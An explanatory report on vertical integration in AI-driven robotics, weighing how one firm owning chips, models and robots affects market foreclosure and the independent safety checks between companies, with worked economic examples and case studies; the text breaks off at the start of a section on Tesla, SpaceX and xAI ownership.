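# Vertical integration from AI models into robots: market power and oversight

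## The parts of an AI robot and the independent checks between them

Vertical integration means that one firm owns or controls successive stages of production. In robotics, the stages run from the chips used to train an AI model to the model itself, the robot it controls, and the software updates the robot receives after it is sold. A robot maker can buy each of these from a different company, but some firms now cover several stages. Tesla designs both a humanoid robot and the computer inside it, and the chipmaker Nvidia also publishes models that control robots.

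Competition authorities examine whether vertically integrated firms shut out rivals or lower costs, but integration also matters for safety. When the chip supplier, model developer, robot maker and buyer are separate companies, any of them may find a dangerous fault and refuse to proceed. A company that does all four jobs inspects its own work. How much protection separation gives depends on what each company knows, what it can refuse and what it stands to lose, which is easier to judge for a specific robot than in general.

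Digit is a two-legged humanoid robot that carries containers around warehouses and factories. Agility Robotics, a company that grew out of Oregon State University, launched it in 2020. The industry is still very young. The company's first public accounts, reviewed in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), show nine customer sites, more than 65,000 operating hours and a $140 million operating loss in 2025.

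### From the training chip to the warehouse floor

Digit's software is first trained in a data centre. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters over a very large number of examples, which takes specialised chips. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a supply chain in which chip designers and manufacturers supply data-centre operators, who run the chips in racks of servers. Robot makers are customers at this layer. Even Figure, a Californian company that builds most of its humanoid itself, planned to spend part of a billion-dollar funding round on Nvidia's training chips, according to Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation*.

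A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and adapts to many tasks. A robot model is a foundation model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works and describes how developers usually build robot models. They start with a model that has learned to connect images with text from large amounts of web data, then train it on recorded robot movements until it can output motor commands. In use, the model receives camera images, an instruction and the robot's current joint positions, and returns a "chunk" of several future actions. Nvidia's GR00T N1 takes about 64 milliseconds to produce a chunk of 16 actions. Google and Nvidia offer robot models for other companies' robots, while Figure keeps its model, Helix, for its own robot.

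Agility Robotics has Google DeepMind and Nvidia as technology partners, according to the trade publication I-Connect007, but it also built a small model of its own that keeps its robot Digit upright while it reaches and lifts. That model has fewer than a million parameters, while most recent robot models have three to seven billion. Agility's *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* compares it to the motor cortex, the part of the human brain that controls voluntary movement. The company trained it in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's physics simulator. According to The Robot Report, the training covered decades of simulated time in three or four days.

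Simulation is attractive because real data is scarce. Language models can learn from text on the web, but no comparable store of robot movements exists, so robot makers have to produce one. Agility Robotics explains in *Agility and AI* that its staff steer Digit by remote control through the same task many times, at its own facility and at customers' sites, and train on the recordings. For simulated practice, it uses Nvidia's tools and MuJoCo, a simulator from Google DeepMind. Kadam and Parsa report that Physical Intelligence's robot model π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot data, and that a recent version of GR00T used 20,000 hours of first-person human video.

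The on-board computer is the chip and board inside the robot that run the model. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, most makers buy it as a ready-made module, most prominently Nvidia's Jetson, while Tesla, the main exception, uses a computer it adapted from its cars. Nvidia (2026) announced in June that Agility would build another Nvidia computer, IGX Thor, into the system its Digit robot uses to detect people nearby.

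The large model that controls a robot can run on a remote server. Google's Gemini Robotics, as Kadam and Parsa describe it, splits the work between a large network on a server and a small one on the robot, and takes about a quarter of a second to go from image to action. This matters for oversight because a supplier that runs the server can cut off a customer whose robots are hurting people, whereas one that has handed over the whole model has much less to withhold.

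McKinsey estimates that actuators, the units of motor, gearbox and electronics that move each joint, account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, sensors for 10 to 20 percent and computing for 10 to 15 percent. Car and electronics suppliers already make ordinary motors, cameras and battery cells in bulk, but precision gearboxes and roller screws come from a handful of specialists. Strong, compact motors also need rare-earth magnets, and China holds about 90 percent of the world's capacity for processing them. Agility began with off-the-shelf motors and had to rework them heavily for the legs of its robot Digit. Verdict reports that the company now sources around 75 percent of its components in the United States.

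Deployment is the last layer, and it continues after delivery. Agility runs a cloud platform, Arc, that connects Digit to a customer's operations and manages the fleet. A customer can rent the robot for about $8,500 a month, with Agility keeping ownership, or buy it for about $200,000 and pay roughly $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility stays connected to the robot either way, and an update can change how a robot behaves after an inspection.

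The connection is itself a hazard. Shelton (2026), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, told US senators about a Chinese humanoid sold in America for under $20,000. Shelton said security researchers had found that it has a flaw that allows remote takeover and that it continuously sends operating data to a distant server. Shelton is Agility's co-founder and has an obvious interest in saying so, but any robot that takes remote commands could have the same flaw, wherever it is made.

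### How firms join the layers, and why

A firm can join two layers by building the second one itself. Figure did this with its actuators, batteries, sensors and electronics. 1X's *NEO Factory* describes how the company makes motors and other critical components for NEO, its household humanoid, in its own Californian plant. A firm can also buy a company that already makes what it needs, as Amazon has done with several small robotics firms. An exclusive contract joins layers without a change of ownership. A supplier promises its chips or its model to one robot maker, or a maker promises to buy from only one supplier. Under common control, the companies stay legally separate but one person or investor directs them all, as Elon Musk does at Tesla and SpaceX.

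Officials who met at the OECD in December 2025 saw mergers, partnerships, long-term commitments and minority shareholdings increasing between the layers of the AI industry. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) credits these arrangements with better coordination and steadier supply, but also records the worry that they restrict or delay rivals' access to critical inputs, which is known as foreclosure. Integration can also benefit buyers by removing the double markup, the two profit margins that a buyer pays when two firms in a supply chain each have market power.

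The form of integration matters to a competition authority because some forms are much easier to see than others. Companies usually have to submit a large merger to the authority before completing it. A company that hires engineers and starts making its own gearboxes needs no such permission, though it may end up owning just as many layers.

Makers give three main reasons for integrating, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is that they can design the body and the model together. Figure designed its third robot around Helix, its AI model. The cameras have twice the frame rate and a quarter of the delay of those on the previous robot, and each palm has a camera so that Helix still has a view when the hand is inside a cupboard. Figure also surveyed the touch sensors on the market, judged that none would survive real use, and developed one that registers three grams of pressure. This plausibly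 explains why a maker would want to develop both the body and the model, but the account is Figure's own and includes no comparison with a robot whose maker bought the model elsewhere.

The case for collecting data from one's own machines is stronger. Figure's robots can upload at ten gigabits a second, or a terabyte in under fifteen minutes at full speed. The Robot Report found that early NEO robots at 1X gather training data while stocking parts on the factory floor. Kadam and Parsa provide some evidence of what such data is worth. They describe RECAP, a training method that combines human demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts. Its developers tried it on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, and on the hardest of these tasks the robot's throughput more than doubled while its failure rate fell by roughly half. A firm with its own fleet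 can collect this kind of data directly, while a firm that sells only models has to ask its customers for it.

Secure supply is the reason to integrate that is most likely to fade. According to McKinsey, many robot makers build their own actuators because no supplier offers suitable ones, and suppliers hold back because orders are too small to justify a production line. Trade policy adds to the risk. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports that Unitree, a Chinese maker, warned investors about the imported materials that make up around 20 percent of its supply chain. But the shortage may already be easing in China. Yicai Global's *Falling Costs, Converging Hardware Push Humanoid Robot Race Toward AI* quotes a parts supplier whose customers used to order custom components for a few dozen robots and now place first orders for as many as 1,000. The founder of EngineAI, a robot developer,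 told the same outlet that a humanoid able to run costs about $14,000 to make, less than half of McKinsey's lowest figure for parts alone. The machines are probably not comparable, and a founder has reason to quote a low number. Still, if robot bodies become a commodity, companies will integrate mainly because of the model and its data.

### Who can stop an unsafe robot

A checkpoint is a party outside the firm that has the information, the power and its own reason to stop or delay a product. It needs all three. A supplier that knows of a fault but has already delivered everything can no longer hold up the product, and one that could refuse to supply but gains from every sale may prefer not to look for faults. Seven kinds of party could be checkpoints for Digit.

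| Party | What it can know | What it can refuse | Its own reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier (Nvidia) | The computer and its safety software; little about the customer's site | Chips, software, support | Reputation and liability, against sales and a shareholding in Agility |
| Model supplier (Google DeepMind) | How the model was built and how it scored in tests | Access, if the model runs on its own servers | Reputation |
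| Robot maker (Agility), as a check on its suppliers | The whole design and the records of the fleet | A faulty chip or model | Liability for the finished robot |
| Buyer (Amazon, the logistics firm GXO) | Its own site and the accidents there | The purchase | Injuries to its own staff |
| Insurer | Past claims, of which there are few | Cover | It pays for the injuries |
| Test body | What the maker submits and what its engineers see | A certificate | Its standing, against fees from the companies it tests |
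| Regulator | Accident reports and inspections | Whatever the law allows | Public duty |

Integration removes entries from this list. If Agility made its own computer and used only its own models, the people who now work for Nvidia and Google DeepMind might do the same tests just as well, but they would report to the executive who wants to ship the robot.

Separate firms can also fall short on each of the conditions, including information. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some robot models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, so a buyer who relies on the score knows less about the robot than the score suggests. Insurers also have limited information, because Digit's 65,000 hours equal about 32 years of full-time work by one person, which is very little experience for pricing the risk of a rare but serious injury. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*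 calls the robot "insurable" without naming an insurer or its terms.

A model supplier can give up its power to cut off robot makers, as Nvidia did when it released a recent version of GR00T under an open licence that lets anyone use and modify it. This helps competition because no robot maker can lose access to the model, but it also means Nvidia cannot withdraw the model from a careless one.

Separate interest is the hardest condition to verify from outside. Nvidia supplies Agility and Amazon buys from it, and both have invested in it, so each owns part of the firm it would have to refuse. Agility's largest order is a three-year, $300 million contract for 1,000 rented robots. Dynamo's *Agility Robotics humanoid*, a venture investor's reading of the accounts, reports that the buyer also receives warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, so the buyer profits if Agility's share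 price rises. The buyer also has a reason to be careful, because the 1,000 robots would work near its own employees. Safety may well be its larger interest, but a warehouse operator with no stake in Agility would not have the competing interest in the share price.

The buyer is a more important check than its place in the table suggests, because much of American workplace law places duties on the buyer as the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, enforces the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep their premises free of recognised hazards. Large warehouse operators therefore want a laboratory that OSHA recognises to audit a robot before it starts work. Digit passed such an audit at an online retailer's fulfilment site, but the result applies only to that site. The engineers examined mechanical hazards, electric shock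 and contact with people.

Regulatory leverage is what an authority can credibly demand or withhold to change a firm's conduct. An agency that must approve a product before sale can withhold approval, and the maker earns nothing from the product until it complies. OSHA's leverage over Agility is indirect, because it can penalise the warehouse, which can then stop renting the robot. An order to switch off every robot of one make is a credible threat while nine sites use them, but less so once hospitals and food distributors depend on them and no other company can take over the work. A vertically integrated firm that makes everything itself has no outside supplier through which an authority could apply pressure, but it also has no supplier to blame, so the authority knows exactly who must fix a fault.

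### Why the number of firms is a poor guide

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that a robot design could contain 1,600 dangerous flaws and that four checkpoints examine it in turn, each catching half of the flaws that reach it. After the first check 800 remain, then 400, then 200, then 100. The four together let through 6.25 percent:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

If one company absorbs the other three and keeps only one check of the same quality, 800 flaws (50 percent) get through. This eightfold increase is the simplest safety argument against integration.

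The multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that a flaw missed by one check is no more likely than any other flaw to be missed by the next. If all four checkpoints miss exactly the same flaws, the last three add nothing, and 800 flaws get through, as with a single check, even though four separate companies have signed off. If the four succeed or fail together on only a fifth of the flaws, or 320, then 160 of those get through, along with 80 of the other 1,280. The total is 240, or 15 percent, more than double the figure for independent checks.

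The same arithmetic can also support integration. One check that catches 93.75 percent of flaws is as effective as four independent checks that each catch half. A firm with the complete design and the records of every machine in its fleet might reach that level, if it wants to.

Checks overlap when the people who make them share tools, data or assumptions, and many of the tools used for Digit come from Nvidia. Agility trained the robot's balance in Nvidia's simulator and is building its detection of people on Nvidia's computer and safety software. Nvidia also runs an inspection laboratory that prepares customers for outside certification. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited the laboratory under the international standard for inspection bodies, and six certification firms, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise it as part of their own process. This may well raise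 the quality of each check, but a wrong assumption at Nvidia, say about how a sensor behaves in dust, could go unnoticed through design, inspection and certification if everyone involved shares it. The engineers who audited Digit at the fulfilment site could examine the machine where it was used, so they are more likely to catch what the others missed.

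## How owning a supplier can shut out rivals or lower prices

A robot maker that buys its model supplier loses an outside check on its product. It may also be able to sell the robot for less, or to keep competitors from buying the model. Economists have changed their minds about which of these to expect. Most were suspicious of vertical integration in the 1950s and 1960s, as Riordan recounts in *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (2005). The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers, then argued that this suspicion had little theory behind it. More recent work uses game theory to identify when the suspicion is justified.

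### Why a monopolist can take its profit only once

Suppose that one company has the only AI model able to control a humanoid robot. Every robot needs one copy, and copying costs nothing. The rest of the robot, the body, costs 20 to make, with all prices in thousands of dollars. The number of robots that buyers want, Q, depends on the price, P:

P = 100 − Q

Suppose also that many equally efficient companies make bodies and compete until they sell at cost. Buyers then pay 20 for the body plus the price of the model. The model company earns the most by charging 40, so the robot's price is 60. It sells 40 copies and earns 1,600.

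If the model company bought all the robot makers, it would face the same buyers and the same costs, so its best choice would still be to sell 40 robots at 60, for a profit of 1,600. Owning the robot makers would add nothing to its profit, because it was already collecting the whole monopoly profit through the price of the model. The legal scholars Richard Posner and Robert Bork made this single-profit argument influential in books published in 1976 and 1978, according to *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026). They concluded that a monopolist that integrates probably has some other motive, such as lowering its costs.

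One such motive is to remove a double markup, which arises when the robot maker has market power too. Suppose a single robot maker pays w for each copy of the model. It chooses Q to maximise its profit, (100 − Q − 20 − w) × Q, so it makes (80 − w)/2 robots. The model company expects this and maximises w × (80 − w)/2, which again gives a model price of 40. But the robot maker now adds its own margin, so the robot sells for 80 and only 20 people buy one. The model company earns 800 and the robot maker 400, for a total of 1,200.

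If they merge, each extra copy of the model costs the combined firm nothing, so it charges 60 per robot, sells 40 and earns 1,600. Buyers pay less and the owners earn more, which is why removing the double markup is the standard defence of vertical mergers.

| Sellers | Model price | Robot price | Robots sold | Joint profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model company, many robot makers | 40 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
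| One model company, one robot maker | 40 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 |
| One firm that makes both | none | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Several model companies, one robot maker | 0 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Many companies at both stages | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 |

Buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay. In the table, a second model company with an equally good product raises buyers' gain as much as the merger does, because competition drives the model's price down to the cost of copying it. (In reality the price has to stay higher than that, or nobody could afford to train a model.) The merger still leaves the robot's price at 60, three times what it would be with competition at both stages. So removing a double markup is a weaker defence of a merger if the merger also discourages a new competitor.

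The two companies could get the same result with a better contract. If the model company charged nothing per copy and a flat fee of up to 1,600, the robot maker would choose a price of 60. Riordan gives the general formula for several robot makers that compete by choosing how many to build. With two of them, the model company should charge 20 per copy and a flat fee of 400 each, which also leads to 40 robots at 60. This kind of contract works only if the makers cannot resell copies to each other, since otherwise one would pay the flat fee and supply the rest.

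### Where the argument breaks down

The single-profit argument needs strong assumptions. Each robot must use a fixed amount of the input, and the monopolist must be able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Riordan doubts that such offers are believable when the monopolist has only a few large customers, because after a refusal it would still gain from listening to a counteroffer.

Another weakness, which the economists Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole found in 1990, is that a monopolist may be unable to keep its promises. Suppose the model company in the example negotiates privately with two robot makers. It plans for each to build 20 robots, which would sell at 60 and earn each maker 800, and it asks each for that 800 as a licence fee. Once the first maker has paid, the model company can earn more by licensing the second to build 30. The price then falls to 50, the second maker earns 900, and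 the first earns only 600 on a licence that cost 800.

Robot makers can foresee this, so neither will pay 800. If each expects the other's private deal to be as large as is profitable, they build about 27 robots each, the price is about 47, and the model company can collect only about 1,420. The model company can avoid this by buying one maker and refusing to supply the other. The merged firm then sells 40 robots at 60 and earns the full 1,600. In this case the merger raises the monopolist's profit by shutting out a competitor and raising the price by almost 30 percent.

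A merger can also improve the monopolist's bargaining position, even if it never refuses to supply rivals. If an independent model company and a robot maker fail to agree, the model company loses sales while they negotiate. If the model company owns a competing robot maker, some of those sales go to its own robots, so it loses less by waiting. Riordan shows that the outside robot maker then gets worse terms.

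A merger can raise a rival's costs even when the supplier is not a monopolist. In 1990, Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop modelled a market with two suppliers and two manufacturers. One supplier merges with a manufacturer and promises not to sell to the other. The remaining supplier then has no competitor for that customer and raises its price, so the merged firm's rival has higher costs even though it can still buy supplies. But the merged firm could now profit by slightly undercutting that higher price, and David Reiffen objected in 1992 that nothing in the model prevents this. The theory is therefore most convincing where the merged firm cannot easily resume selling, for instance because it has redesigned its AI model to fit only its own robot.

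Thomas Krattenmaker and Salop proposed a practical test for such cases in 1986. An investigator first asks whether the conduct significantly raises rivals' costs, and then whether this lets the firm raise its own prices. Harm to a rival is not enough, because if five other robot makers can still get AI models cheaply, the merged firm cannot charge more just because a sixth is struggling.

American railways offer some evidence on whether monopolists collect the whole profit at one stage. Riordan describes a 1992 study by Grimm, Winston and Evans of routes where one railway had a monopoly on part of the journey and faced competitors on the rest. Shippers did significantly better where more railways competed. Under the single-profit argument, the competition should have made no difference to them, because the monopolist would take the full profit on its own stretch. Riordan notes that limits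 on railway rates could explain the result, since a regulated monopolist cannot charge the full monopoly price on its own stretch. The same might apply to any supplier whose prices a regulator watches.

### Ability, incentive and effect

Competition authorities have turned these theories into a three-part test. They examine whether the merged firm would be able to foreclose its rivals, whether it would gain from doing so, and whether buyers would end up worse off. The European Commission set out this test in its 2008 guidelines on vertical mergers, and the British authority uses the same steps. The Commission has since drafted a replacement for its guidelines.

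A merged firm's ability to shut out rivals depends mostly on what alternatives they have. In input foreclosure, the firm withholds or worsens something its rivals need, which shuts them out only if they have no comparable source. In customer foreclosure, it stops buying from rival suppliers, which hurts them only if they cannot find enough other buyers. A robot maker that buys a model developer could do either. It could refuse to supply the model to other robot makers, or it could stop testing other developers' models on its robots, which would deprive those developers of the data.

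The incentive depends on simple arithmetic. Each time the merged firm loses a sale of its model to a rival robot maker, it gives up the margin on that model, u. Some of the rival's lost buyers will choose the merged firm's robot instead, and on each of those it earns its full margin, r. If D is the share who switch, refusing to supply the rival pays when

D × r > u

Suppose a merged firm earns $6,000 on each model it sells to a rival robot maker and $15,000 on each robot it sells itself (both figures are invented). Refusing to supply the rival raises the firm's profit if more than 40 percent (6,000/15,000) of the rival's buyers switch to the firm's robots. If the rival sells 1,000 robots a year, refusal costs the firm $6 million in model sales. If 30 percent of the rival's buyers switch, the firm earns back $4.5 million, for a net loss of $1.5 million. If half of them switch, it earns $7.5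 million, for a net gain of $1.5 million.

Market shares give a rough first estimate of D. If the merged firm has 30 percent of the market and the rival has 20 percent, and the rival's buyers switch to the remaining firms in proportion to their size, the merged firm gets 30/80 of them, or 37.5 percent, which is slightly too few. But this estimate may be wrong if the two robots are unusually similar, or if many buyers would go back to hiring people instead of buying another robot.

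A second model supplier changes the calculation considerably. The rival can now keep building robots with the other supplier's model and loses only some of its buyers. If L is the share it loses, refusal pays when

L × D × r > u

The merged firm still gives up $6,000 on every robot the rival makes, but it can win customers only from L, the share of buyers the rival loses. If the other model is nearly as good and the rival loses a quarter of its buyers, then D, the share of those lost buyers who switch to the merged firm, would have to be 160 percent for refusal to break even, which is impossible. Refusal cannot be profitable unless the rival loses at least 40 percent of its sales.

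However, competition between model suppliers also reduces u, which makes refusing to supply a rival more attractive. If the margin on a model falls to $1,000, the merged firm gives up very little by refusing, and L × D needs to be only about 7 percent for refusal to be profitable. That threshold is just reached if the rival loses a quarter of its buyers and 30 percent of those switch to the merged firm. An authority therefore has to check how good the alternative model is, not just whether one exists.

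The formula also leaves out several factors. Cutting off one robot maker may scare away the firm's other customers, which makes refusal less attractive. But the firm gains more from refusal if it puts more of its own robots into use, because each one supplies training data. The firm can also raise the price or worsen the service instead of refusing outright.

Even if a firm has the ability and incentive to shut out rivals, the authority still has to weigh the harm to buyers against any savings. In the earlier example, a merger cut the price from 80 to 60 by removing a double markup. If it also drove out another robot maker, the authority would have to estimate both effects on price and compare them. Doing this before the merger matters because American law seldom requires a company to deal with its rivals afterward.

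### Worse service instead of refusal

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI supplier that runs a model on its own servers, sells access to application developers and offers a competing application. The supplier can slow the answers that rivals receive or withhold features from them. A robot maker whose model runs on a competitor's server would face the same risk, and it might find a delay of a few tenths of a second hard to prove.

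In Besanson's model there is one supplier and a number of identical rivals. The quality of each application is a weighted average of the service it gets from the model and the developer's own work. The supplier sets an access fee and decides how good a service to give itself and its rivals. Rivals then decide whether to enter, and consumers choose among the applications. The supplier gives itself better service than its rivals if

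α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from winning customers, which grows with α, the weight of the model in the application's quality, and with m, the margin on the supplier's own application. S is the supplier's share of the application market, and s is each rival's share. The right side is the fees at risk, which depend on the access fee p, the probability ρ that a rival enters, the sensitivity η of entry to quality, and the quality q that rivals receive.

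The comparison is again D × r against u, except that a rival that gets poor service but stays keeps paying its fee. The supplier can therefore win some of the rival's customers while still collecting the fee, so it loses less money by degrading the service than by refusing it. In the model, rivals also respond to worse service by investing less in their own applications, because improvements would win them fewer customers. This adds to the harm to consumers.

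Besanson then estimates the size of the difference in service for several companies, on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for the consumer business of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The paper presents these as illustrations, but the Google figure does not follow from its own formula. With the values it lists for Google (α of 0.80, a margin of 0.40 and 20 rivals), the left side of the formula is at most about 0.084, and the right side must still be subtracted from that to get the gap. The direction of the effects is more believable than the ranking of the companies.

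Besanson's analysis also assumes a single supplier, which is a serious limitation. Besanson acknowledges that many businesses now use software that sends requests to whichever AI model is best or cheapest, which weakens the incentive to degrade service. The concern is greatest when a customer has built its product around one model. In a two-period version of the analysis, Besanson finds that a supplier may treat rivals equally at first, wait until switching has become expensive, and then worsen their service to just short of the point where leaving would be worthwhile.

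A supplier can also keep its best model to itself or share it only with selected partners. Cutting off a careless robot maker is a safety measure, while cutting off a competent one that competes with the supplier's own robot is foreclosure. Outsiders have difficulty telling which is happening because the supplier can cite safety in both cases. Besanson proposes that a supplier should publish its reason for restricting access, include competitors that have a comparable need, and state the conditions for a wider release. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a model with strong cybersecurity abilities to about a dozen partners. Besanson judges that Anthropic met these three requirements, partly because the partners included Google and Microsoft, both competitors.

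### When a merger of developer and deployer helps

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the risk that a company merging with its model developer could get stuck with that developer's model when a better one arrives. This risk is separate from that of rivals being refused supply.

Their economic model has two periods. In the first, one developer sells its AI model to a deployer, which adapts it into a product. The developer sets a high or low fee per use and decides how much technical information to publish. Published information makes the developer's AI model easier to adapt, but some of it also helps with a competitor's, which arrives in the second period. Meanwhile, the deployer learns from experience how to work with the first developer's AI model, and this learning does not carry over to the competitor's. In the second period, the deployer chooses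 the AI model that is more profitable for it.

In the economic model of Xu and colleagues, if the developer and the deployer merge, the fee between them disappears and the developer publishes everything it can, so the deployer does more to adapt the product. But in the main version, the merged firm must keep using its own AI model in the second period. Xu and colleagues find that integration raises profits and benefits consumers when learning is strong, but can lower profits and harm consumers when learning is weak.

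The paper's charts use example values to illustrate the size of these effects. Without a merger and with weak learning, the deployer puts 3.1 units of effort into adapting the product in the first period. In the second, it switches to the newcomer, which is much easier to adapt, and puts in 14.1. The merged firm puts in 6.25 in the first period, about twice as much as the independent deployer. If it learns nothing from that experience, it puts in 6.25 again in the second period, less than half the independent deployer's 14.1.

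Under the same formulas, the merger can profit the two firms while harming consumers. It becomes profitable once the merged firm's experience cuts its later adaptation costs by about 44 percent, but it harms consumers unless the cut reaches about 52 percent. Although the exact figures depend on invented values, the gap between them is a reason not to treat the firms' willingness to merge as evidence that buyers will gain.

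Xu and colleagues also let the merged firm use the competitor's model for some of its work. This makes consumers better off, provided the firm uses the competitor's model when that model is the better choice. For a robot maker with its own AI model, the important question would be how much of its experience is tied to that model. Unlike knowledge of how one particular model fails, recordings of a robot folding laundry could probably help train any model. The paper does not model robots, and it treats the quality of the underlying models as fixed, so it cannot show whether integration speeds up or slows research.

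### What happened in cable television and soft drinks

The measured effects of vertical integration are smaller than the theories might suggest, and they go in both directions. Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied American sports channels, some of which belonged to cable companies, in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*. Satellite companies, the cable companies' main competitors, needed the same channels. For part of the industry, federal rules required channel owners to supply their competitors, a form of access remedy.

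The economists used data from 2000 to 2010 to estimate how households choose a television service and how companies negotiate over channels. They then simulated changes in the ownership of 26 regional sports channels. When the rules were in force, integration reduced cable prices by an average of 1.2 percent, or 67 cents a month, and more cable systems carried the channels. The total benefit was 43 cents per household per month.

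Without the rules, the owner refused to supply its satellite rivals in 4 of the 26 cases. In the other 22 it supplied them but charged 18 percent more on average. Integration still brought an average net benefit of 38 to 39 cents a month, so foreclosure cancelled only about a tenth of the gain. In the four markets where rivals lost the channel, however, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero.

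Refusal became profitable when the cable company served more than about 85 percent of the households it could reach. This fits the incentive formula, because a company that already has most of the market will gain most of the customers who leave a rival. Crawford and colleagues caution that they did not model investment. If satellite companies grew weaker over several years and spent less on their service, the long-term harm could exceed these estimates.

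The study also tests whether a merged firm acts as one, as most theory assumes. When the cable companies set prices and chose channels, they valued a dollar of profit at their own channel at only 79 cents. So a merger may remove less of the double markup than the textbook calculation predicts. But the companies took full account of the profit from denying a channel to a rival.

Luco and Marshall (2020), in *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, found a less obvious harm. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo make concentrate, which bottling companies turn into drinks. In 2009 and 2010 the two companies bought some of their largest bottlers. Many of the bottlers they bought also produced drinks for a competitor, Dr Pepper Snapple. The economists could therefore compare the price of the same drink in places with and without an integrated bottler, using weekly data from shops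 in 50 metropolitan areas.

Coca-Cola and PepsiCo drinks from the integrated bottlers became 0.8 to 1.2 percent cheaper, though some of these estimates are imprecise. Dr Pepper Snapple's drinks from the same bottlers became 1.2 to 1.5 percent more expensive. After the merger, a bottler earned the whole margin on Coke but only part of the margin on Dr Pepper, so it gained by raising the price of Dr Pepper to shift some customers to Coke. Dr Pepper Snapple's revenue fell by 1.3 percent compared with other areas, even though nobody refused to supply or distribute anything.

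Similarly, if a company that sells warehouse robots with a choice of AI models bought one of the model developers, it would have a reason to raise the price of the robots that use the other models. Luco and Marshall conclude that when a merged firm sells several products, authorities should not presume that removing a double markup is good for buyers.

Research on other industries is similarly divided. Luco and Marshall cite Hortaçsu and Syverson, who found that integration between cement and concrete producers lowered prices, and Hastings and Gilbert, who found that integration raised wholesale petrol prices. In all these studies, a merger's effect depends on market details, such as the integrated firm's market share and whether its rivals have another supplier. None of the studies involves a product that its supplier can alter remotely after the sale, as is normal for an AI robot.

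### Do today's AI suppliers shut out rivals?

In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, the competition-law scholars Stucke and Ezrachi fear that large technology companies will gain control of AI much as they did with smartphones and online search. They point out that developers depend on a few sources of chips, cloud computing and models, though their facts mostly date from 2024. A supplier that begins to compete with its customers could remove their products from its app store, cut them off from its model or give them slower answers. Stucke and Ezrachi also expect suppliers to offer generous terms until customers depend on them, and harsher terms later.

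Their concern is that r in the formula changes. A model company that makes no language-teaching app has no reason to harm one that does, since it earns nothing from the app's lost users. It gains a reason if it launches its own language app, because some of those users may switch to it. Stucke and Ezrachi also found that OpenAI's and Google's terms of service prohibited customers from using the companies' services to develop competing models. Such a clause protects the supplier from competition by its own customers, even if the supplier never cuts anyone off.

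Barnett argues that the evidence from AI partnerships weighs against foreclosure. Training a large model takes more money than venture investors will usually risk, so developers get capital and computing power from technology companies and contribute their expertise. Barnett accepts that foreclosure can happen and considers the American case against Microsoft in the browser market a coherent example. But foreclosure requires a rival that is at least as efficient as the firm excluding it and has no alternatives.

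The main example is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Barnett observes that if Microsoft intended to keep OpenAI's technology to itself, it failed. Microsoft committed about $13 billion and was at first OpenAI's only cloud provider. That exclusivity was reduced to a right of first refusal in January 2025, which Microsoft gave up in October 2025. OpenAI has also bought computing from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, licensed its chatbot to Apple, and sold its services to businesses for less than Microsoft charged.

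Barnett also counts 648 investments by 13 large technology companies in AI firms between July 2019 and December 2025, most of them in applications and tools, where there are many competitors. The count is rough, since the article puts 25 firms in Microsoft's portfolio in one place and about 96 in another. By itself, the count is also weak evidence about foreclosure, which depends on the terms attached to each investment.

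Barnett has the better evidence on the arrangements that existed at the end of 2025. Stucke and Ezrachi mostly describe what suppliers could do, and they list reasons why it may not happen, including cheaper computing and better open models. But the OpenAI example is only partly reassuring. OpenAI had the most popular chatbot in the world and could negotiate as an equal, which a small robot maker cannot. Microsoft also loosened its terms while American, British and European authorities were examining the partnership. Besanson thinks that competition and regulatory scrutiny together explain why Microsoft also began offering Anthropic's models in its office software, so Microsoft's good behaviour may depend partly on the scrutiny that Barnett considers premature.

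Barnett's defence covers partnerships in which the investor has a minority stake and the developer can sell to others. It does not apply to a company that owns both the model and the robot and sells its model to nobody else. Such a company has no contract to loosen, and its rivals have to rely on other suppliers from the start.

The disagreement over timing is harder to settle with evidence. Stucke and Ezrachi believe it is much easier to keep a market open than to reopen it, and want authorities to consider structural separation more often. Barnett replies that blocking partnerships may prevent independent developers from starting, leaving model development to the few companies rich enough to do it internally. In robotics, that would mean more vertical integration.

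## Tesla, SpaceX and xAI: common control from chip plant to robot

Tesla, the American electric-car maker, designs the humanoid robot Optimus, the chip for its on-board computer and the model that moves it. It sells neither the chip nor the model to other robot makers. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also runs SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company that bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Tesla and SpaceX are planning a chip plant together. They tried to merge in late 2026 and failed, so the layers still belong to two companies, both run by Musk.

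### Who owns what

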